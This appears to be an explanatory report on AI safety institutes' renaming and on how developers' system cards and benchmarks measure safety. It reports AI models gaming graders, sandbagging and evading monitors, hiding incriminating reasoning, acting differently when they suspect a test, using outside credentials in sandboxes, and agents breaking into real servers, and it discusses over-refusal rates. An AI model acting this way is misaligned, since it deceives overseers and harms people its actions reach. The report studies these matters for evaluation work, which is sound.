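The American renaming had a much more openly political purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Republican complaints about "woke AI" are also partly about censorship. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name.

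Lutnick objected to the use of national security as a pretext, but most of the centre's new tasks concerned national security:

- It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- It would compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, and look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in the latter.
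- It would help write voluntary standards, and would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

The centre was also meant to be the industry's main contact in the US government. An agency can both test a company's models and defend the company against foreign regulators, but a finding that the models were dangerous would strengthen those regulators' case.

Loss of control is not on this list, although the word "demonstrable" may leave some room for it. A sceptic could have called it speculative in June 2025, but parts of it had been demonstrated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. Bias isn't on the list either, but the political content of Chinese models is. The centre's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how easily an attacker could hijack agents built on them and how often the models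 repeated the Chinese government's narratives. A British official following Kyle's letter would probably have put the second test under freedom of speech or bias.

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, for reasons unrelated to safety. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the change to President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". In September 2026 Trump signed an order telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Early writers on AI safety used "super intelligence" for machines smarter than any human, but in American government documents the term now also covers ordinary chatbots.

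ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had no permanent leader in 2026. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that findings could be altered or toned down to suit the industry, while others thought a closer link to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

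It could use the money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The centre still publishes some material. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's 24 November request for public comments on a draft document. "Uplift" normally means how much an AI system improves somebody's ability to do something dangerous, such as making a weapon. But a draft about methods is much less sensitive than verdicts on particular companies' models, which Congress had asked about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it.

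### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator.

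The announcement gives no reason for dropping "safety". One likely reason is that two of the most prominent members no longer had the word in their own names. "Measurement" also has the advantage of being uncontroversial. The American government can support better measurement without accepting that AI needs more regulation, and another member can use the same methods to decide what to regulate.

The network's later work fits its new name. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to define a test's aim, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's best performance. The guidance is useful for testing risks involving either nerve agents or medicine doses,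 but it doesn't cover which of the two a government should worry about.

### Who kept the word

The same account of the Seoul meeting mentions contributions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, so some members of the network still had "safety" in their names. France's member, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, had "security" in its name from the beginning, but the French word *sécurité* covers much of what English speakers call safety. Road safety, for example, is *sécurité routière*.

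The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and is the best-known official document on AI safety, also kept the word. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and Britain's renamed AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered many kinds of harm from general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright, job losses and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control.

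The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, focuses on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers reliability, the labour market and threats to people's autonomy, but no longer has a separate section on bias. Its scope therefore narrowed in one of the same ways as the British institute's, but the report kept its title.

### "Safety" in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 British politicians were using "AI safety" freely again. In September Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to ask what the break-in at Hugging Face meant for "the UK's AI safety framework", and whether voluntary commitments from the companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

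Narayan promised in an October speech that the institute would take a significant role in shaping technical standards. The speech opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The AI Security Institute has roughly the opposite problem, with more than a hundred technical experts but, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

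At the end of November, the institute's directors sent their own warning to Burnham, who had taken office in July, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also raised the possibility that AI could build more capable AI without human involvement.

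They still used the word "safety" for the techniques meant to address the problem. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that these will be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes another passage, which refers to "AI safety and security techniques" together and adds that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This last problem is one of alignment and doesn't involve an attacker.

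Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should be a force for good that stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

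The British government is therefore using "safety" again, but mainly to refer to catastrophic risk. None of the four guardrails mentions bias or misinformation, although "a force for good" could be stretched to cover either. The institute has kept the name Kyle gave it.

### Weighing the explanations

Kyle's explanation that the new name was more accurate was partly true in February 2025. Weapons, hacking and crime are security subjects, and the institute had published more about them than about bias. But the name is less accurate now, because it is a poor fit for the institute's research on persuasion and emotional dependence and for the November letter's warning about losing control of AI.

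With the change, the government also removed bias from the institute's remit and ended the institute's offer of money for research on it. The loss was probably small compared with the rest of the institute's work, but it was larger than the word "won't" suggested. Critics who concluded from the name that the institute had abandoned safety as a whole overstated the loss.

A third explanation is that the new name gave the institute political cover. The timing supports this, because in the same week the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer saw the name change as part of a British strategy of following Trump's policies. The need for political cover would also explain why Kyle said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech, which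 it had never policed but which American critics of "safety" cared about a great deal. None of this proves what Kyle intended, and the reason he gave was what the public expected of such a body. But a government that wanted to protect its research on dangerous models from a hostile ally would have acted in much the same way, by giving up the most contested subject, renaming the institute and continuing the research.

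If that was the plan, it worked better at home than in Washington. The institute kept its researchers and took on more work, but the new name evidently did not guarantee it access to American models. In September 2026, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

The institute's closeness to defence is a weaker explanation for the timing, because it predates the new name. The institute grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board, in September 2023, already included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The new name made this relationship more visible, and Kyle's letter added partners. But Khlaaf's worry about frontier models in military systems would be just as serious if the institute had kept "Safety" in its name.

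The ties to industry are harder to dismiss. On the day the government announced the new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. That made it a prospective customer of a company whose models its institute tests. Anthropic also became a partner in the Alignment Project. In her September letter, Onwurah raised what she called a "clear conflict of interest" at ARIA, a separate government research agency, whose chair had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping the public post.

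These ties do not seem to have stopped the institute from criticising its partners, since it has published damaging findings about both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The greater danger is that a company might refuse to provide its next model. Changing "Security" back to "Safety" would not give the institute the power to force a company to hand over a model. Under present arrangements, that would require an Act of Parliament.

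## What do developers mean when they call a new model safer?

Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to a new model only if the developer agrees, so outsiders depend heavily on what developers report about their own products. Their main source is the system card, in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. In a single card, a developer may call the model safer for several largely unrelated reasons.

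OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety, which the company also published separately as a *Safety overview* (2026). According to OpenAI, Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", resists jailbreaks better, is better aligned and is less likely to obey instructions hidden in a web page. It is also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to what it is doing. These points come from different tests, and a higher score on some of those tests means a more dangerous model.

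### Refusing too little and too much

To find out whether a model refuses what it should, testers give it requests that the developer's policies forbid it to fulfil. OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate:

safe completion rate = conversations in which no reply or action breaks the policies ÷ all conversations tested

"Safe" here means consistent with OpenAI's policies, which mainly cover content such as hate speech and advice on crime. If the hospital's assistant recommended ten times the correct dose of insulin, its answer might well count as safe.

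By 2025 OpenAI's models were passing the standard version of this test almost perfectly, and OpenAI reported that the test no longer gave a useful signal. The company now uses harder conversations, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the test informative again, but it favours new models. For example, if an old model mishandles 100 of 10,000 conversations and a new one mishandles a different 100, they are equally safe, but on a test made from the old model's failures the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%. OpenAI warns that the scores don't measure how often its models go wrong in ordinary use.

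A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so developers also count needless refusals, such as refusing to tell a nurse what dose of a painkiller is lethal. Making a model more cautious or more lenient usually improves one measure and worsens the other. OpenAI plots the two against each other, and Astra did better on both than its two predecessors, which suggests that it has become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

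Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are more mixed. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it rarely refused harmless requests. Its rate of harmless answers to single questions was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of answers about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, which looks more like leniency than better judgement.

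A refusal can also be a failure. UK AISI asked models to help with AI safety research and saw it as an improvement that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused much less often than earlier models.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. The first uses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and hacking, and the score is the share that the model refuses. Other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to score badly. To check whether Astra could also resist attacks unlike those in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used for training.

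In the second test, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach as the conversation goes on. It gets a fixed number of attempts, n, and the model succeeds only if it withstands all of them. If each attempt had the same independent chance q of working,

chance of withstanding all n attempts = (1 − q)ⁿ

A figure for resistance to jailbreaks means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model would withstand 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

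The grader can also be wrong. In December 2025 OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and found that one version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor. Staff investigated and traced some of the errors to the automatic grader.

Developers test separately for prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction comes from material the model reads, like the white text in the hospital's email. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. At those rates, if the hospital's assistant received 500 hostile emails, it would obey about 19 before Astra and about one with it. The test uses attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also trains its models against, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a security firm, run its own tests.

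### Factual errors

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* includes tests for hallucinations, which "measure when a model makes factual errors". The company's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists hallucinations and health under "Baseline Model Safety Evaluations", alongside forbidden content and deception. Engineers would count most factual errors as failures of reliability, not safety.

Other developers sometimes list safety and reliability separately. Google DeepMind tests its models for "safety, reliability, and helpfulness", and Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers to standards for "safety, security, and reliability". A hospital that wants to know how often a model invents a drug interaction may have to look under different headings depending on the developer.

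Health scores can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's nearly three weeks after the release, because it had set up the test wrongly.

### Dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do to help someone cause serious harm, or what it could do by itself. Developers compare the results with thresholds in their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines these as capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". When a model crosses a threshold, the developer normally adds safeguards, but may also delay or restrict the release.

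| Developer | Threshold | What a model at that level can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology | Meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm |
| OpenAI | Critical, hacking | Find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help make new kinds |

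Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in that way. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams spent 16 hours on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

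Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that such judgements are "a function of vibes", because Anthropic did not explain what result would have crossed the threshold. He disputes another decision, on whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to cross a threshold. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had argued that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. Shortly before the launch of Mythos 5.2, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times. Because that estimate is so close to two, the conclusion depends heavily on how one measures the pace.

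Some developers have published no such tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, and DeepSeek had reported none for R1. Because the companies had published such different amounts, a reader who saw only the warnings might have concluded that Claude was the more dangerous model.

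### Deception and reckless action

Other tests check whether a model cheats, deceives its user or exceeds its authority when it has the chance. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is part of the evidence for calling it "better aligned". Six days after the release, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model will behave reliably in other settings.

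OpenAI also looks for what it calls metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded or monitored. OpenAI treats this as more serious if the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. For example, a coding agent might work out what the grader checks and write a program that passes the check without doing the job.

A developer can find a fault of this kind and still release the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) traces the break-ins of summer 2026 partly to motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, two problems the company had described in earlier system cards.

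### What each developer counts as safety

Google describes a new model in a short model card and covers severe risks in a separate report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to cover limitations, mitigations and "safety performance". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, hacking, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

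xAI has used a narrower definition. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model's "safety profile" consists of malicious use and loss of control.

| Developer and model | Filed under "safety" | Filed under other headings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Model Safety": answers and actions within policy, protection of teenagers, image requests | Jailbreaks and hidden instructions ("Robustness"), misaligned behaviour ("Alignment"), hacking ability (Preparedness Framework) |
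| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | "Agentic safety": malicious tasks, influence campaigns, hidden instructions | Refusals, child safety, mental health and bias ("Safeguards and harmlessness"), weapons and AI research (Responsible Scaling Policy), hacking ability |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 series | "Safety performance" in the model card, and severe risks in the Frontier Safety Framework report | Reliability and helpfulness, which Google names as separate standards |
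| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Malicious use, loss of control | Weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation ("dual-use capabilities") |

The headings don't reliably show what a company considers important. OpenAI's "Safety Overview" covers nearly everything in its row, but only part of that appears under "Model Safety". A covert campaign to sway voters could come under agentic safety at Anthropic, severe risk at Google and dual-use capability at xAI. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for GPT-6 Cyber next to one for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images.

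A company can also change its approach. In April, xAI kept dual-use capabilities apart from Grok 4.20's safety profile. In June, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) put all three of its groups of tests, including those for dual-use capabilities, under "safety evaluation". For Grok 4.5, xAI said the card's main purpose was to detail what the model can do.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines documents including Meta's *Safety & Preparedness Report* for its model Muse Spark, and argues that outsiders should be able to trace each safety claim back to a measured behaviour and forward to the risk that remains. In most model cards, this is easier for claims about refusals than for claims about risk thresholds, because refusals can be counted, while a committee has to interpret many results to make a decision about a threshold.

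### Safer and more dangerous at once

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still pose more risk, because risk depends on severity as well as likelihood. Suppose an older agent does something reckless in one task out of 100 and causes €100 of damage each time. A newer one does so in one task out of 1,000, but causes €1 million of damage each time because it has more skill and access. Expected damage per task rises from €1 to €1,000.

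Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not put the model on general sale. According to *Overview*, a third-party wiki about the card, Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned model and also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier.

Astra's better behaviour likewise did not exempt it from OpenAI's strictest rules. Because Astra had reached the Critical level, the company needed safeguards even for use by its own staff. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use. It also paused any work that did not yet comply. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that at first only a group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced hacking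 abilities.

Greater ability can also make those safeguards less effective. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When researchers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. In OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than Sol to break rules overall. But if a future model were inclined to misbehave, the monitors would catch less of it.

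### The model and the filters around it

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had made a powerful new model "safe for general use". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable has filters that detect requests on risky topics and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos, which went to a small group of security organisations, has some of the filters removed. So the claim that Fable is safe for general use depends on filters that are not part of the model.

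Filters also catch harmless requests, as Fable 5's did because Anthropic set them cautiously. Anthropic reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, than for Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% for hacking and 40% for biology, and Anthropic considers the protection as robust as before.

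A drop in the number of blocked requests doesn't by itself show that the filters have improved. Suppose the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new ones block 450. If those 450 include all 100 dangerous requests, the filters are much better. If they include only 70, the new filters have let 30 dangerous requests through, but the number of blocks has still fallen by 55%. To tell the difference, somebody has to attack the filters and see what gets past.

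Developers also differ in whether they test with filters on. OpenAI runs most of its refusal and jailbreak tests on the bare model, but tested the protection of teenagers with extra safeguards in place. Astra improved in all six categories of the teenage test, most of all on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without its production safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of the model with the standing instructions that its customers' version receives, and describes the input filter separately. Refusal rates from different cards are therefore hard to compare, and the tests may also measure different things.

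Both kinds of result are useful to the hospital. If it uses the developer's own service, the filters will also protect it, but they mostly screen for hackers and weapon makers and wouldn't detect a wrong dose. xAI states that Grok 4.6 is not intended for autonomous high-stakes decisions in medicine without appropriate human oversight and expert validation. That warning is more useful than any jailbreak score for deciding whether the hospital should keep its pharmacists.

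### Claude Mythos 5.2

Mythos has fewer filters, so the model's own restraint matters more for customers with access to it. Anthropic tested that restraint in a sandbox, a closed environment where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. The testers weakened the sandbox so that the model could reach passwords and files outside it, and counted how often the model used them. Pogorelec reports the results, and Kovacs (2026) also highlights them in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The table shows them alongside two other measurements.

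| What Anthropic measured | Earlier model | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws that the model rediscovered | 78.3% (Mythos 5.1) | 89.6% |
| Sandbox scenarios in which it used outside passwords or files | 39% (Mythos 5) | 3.1% |
| Audit records in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | 35% (Mythos 5.1) | 43% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, and a lack of skill can't explain it, because Mythos 5.2 is better at hacking than the models before it. The test also seems to detect a tendency that matters in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5, which scored 39%, had gone beyond its task in nine of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Opus 5.5, released in September, also scored low, at 3.3%, and the 0.2-point gap is too small to show which of the two newer models is more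 careful.

Every scenario gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, so the expected rate in ordinary work is lower than 3.1%. But about one in 32 scenarios would still be too high for an agent that often came across stray passwords.

The results are harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is in a test. The AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results may not predict what it will do elsewhere. Suppose it is suspicious in a share s of the scenarios. Then

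measured rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when unsuspecting

If the model is suspicious in 96% of scenarios (s = 96%), a measured rate of 3.1% could mean that it is reckless in about 3% of cases whether or not it is suspicious. It could also mean that the model is never reckless when it is suspicious and reckless in 77.5% of the other cases, since the remaining 4% of scenarios would account for the entire 3.1%. The 96% comes from a different test, so this calculation only illustrates how little the average can rule out. Nothing in the published results suggests that the true figure is near 77.5%.

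A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's measure tries to identify when it does act on it. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such scores in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records and 36% of Opus 5.5's. If 43% were the right value of s for the sandbox test, the model's rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be at most 5.4%.

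The post's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave well to impress the testers, or it may take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as some models did in the incidents of summer 2026. If Mythos 5.2 takes more risks for this reason, the sandbox test could exaggerate its recklessness. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and rerunning the same scenarios.

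Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, but still rates the risk of catastrophic misalignment as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. Anthropic bases the rating partly on behaviour tests, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the harm if one did misbehave. Like a safety case, the report makes separate claims and gives evidence for each. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware of testing more often than Anthropic believes.

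Records of what models did outside alignment tests could help show whether a new model is safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, after the summer's break-ins, the company searched about 481 million records for signs that its models had reached the internet and caused harm. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. But many of the records came from tests and training, and the search took place two months before the release of Mythos 5.2.

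## Do different safety tests measure the same thing?

A hospital that compares system cards will find separate scores for refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and reckless behaviour. If models that do well on one of these tests generally do well on the others, the hospital can rely on a single score. But safety scores might also rise together because more capable models do better on all the tests, which would be less reassuring.

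### Safety scores that track ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. A close link would make safetywashing easy, because any general upgrade would raise the safety score. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. This gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
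2. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of twelve weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1.
4. Use each model's weighted total as its capability score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
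5. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and correlate the two rankings.

The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so a single number captured most of the differences between the models. For the last step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

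where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give +1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If five models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on safety, four of them are one place out, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Researchers used MT-Bench as a test of alignment. It consists of 80 conversational questions, and an AI judge grades the answers by criteria meant to match what people prefer. Its correlation with capability was 0.787, while the twelve capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.675 on average, so by this measure MT-Bench was hard to tell apart from a test of capability.

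| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats ages, genders and races alike | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
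| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The negative correlations show that some problems got worse as models improved. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to contain more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The weapons result is almost inevitable, because WMDP tests knowledge and treats a lower score as safer. It also doesn't measure whether a model would share that knowledge with a user.

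Sometimes a test's result depends more on the scoring formula than on the questions. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, a model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is right more often. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and Brier score performance. With a formula that isolates the calibration error, the correlation fell to 0.201.

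Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. A property can also matter even if it correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model gets fewer doses wrong, the hospital's patients are safer, even if the model's developer did no special safety work. Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know where safety researchers should spend their time, and they argued that problems larger models will solve anyway deserve less of it.

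The results also cover only models from 2024 and earlier. A new training method could change any of these correlations, so Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking them regularly.

### One model, first and last

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They ran models released in 2024 and 2025 on several benchmarks, and 18 models completed these three:

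- **R-Judge** gives the model 571 records of what other agents did and asks it to label each one safe or unsafe.
- **InjecAgent** tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in material that its tools return, like the white text in the hospital's email.
- **AgentHarm** asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps, and measures how much of each task it completes.

The three benchmarks put the 18 models in different orders. These are five of them, with 1 as the safest possible score:

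| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: hidden instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, last on this R-Judge measure and second to last on InjecAgent, where it obeyed about two thirds of the hidden instructions. A developer who looked only at AgentHarm would choose it as the safest model.

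Llama-3.1-8B's AgentHarm score may also make it look safer than it is. The scorer counts how many of a task's grading criteria the agent met and ignores whether it refused, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B is a weak model and may have tried some tasks and failed. Weakness can't fully explain its score, though, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on graduate-level science questions and still scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

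Wang and colleagues don't see the disagreement as a fault in any of the benchmarks, because recognising danger in a record, resisting a hidden instruction and refusing to help a criminal are different behaviours. It would be a mistake to use one benchmark as a substitute for the others.

### A good score for no judgement

R-Judge's official score does have a fault. It is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

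F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that really are unsafe, p. Therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.947.

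Real models that behave very differently can also get almost the same F1. o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and about 55% of the unsafe ones (the second figure is calculated from the published results), which gave it an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B labelled nearly everything unsafe, and its F1 works out at about 0.70. If they monitored the hospital's medicine orders, o3-mini would miss many bad orders, while Llama-3.1-8B would flag almost every order and the staff would stop paying attention to its warnings.

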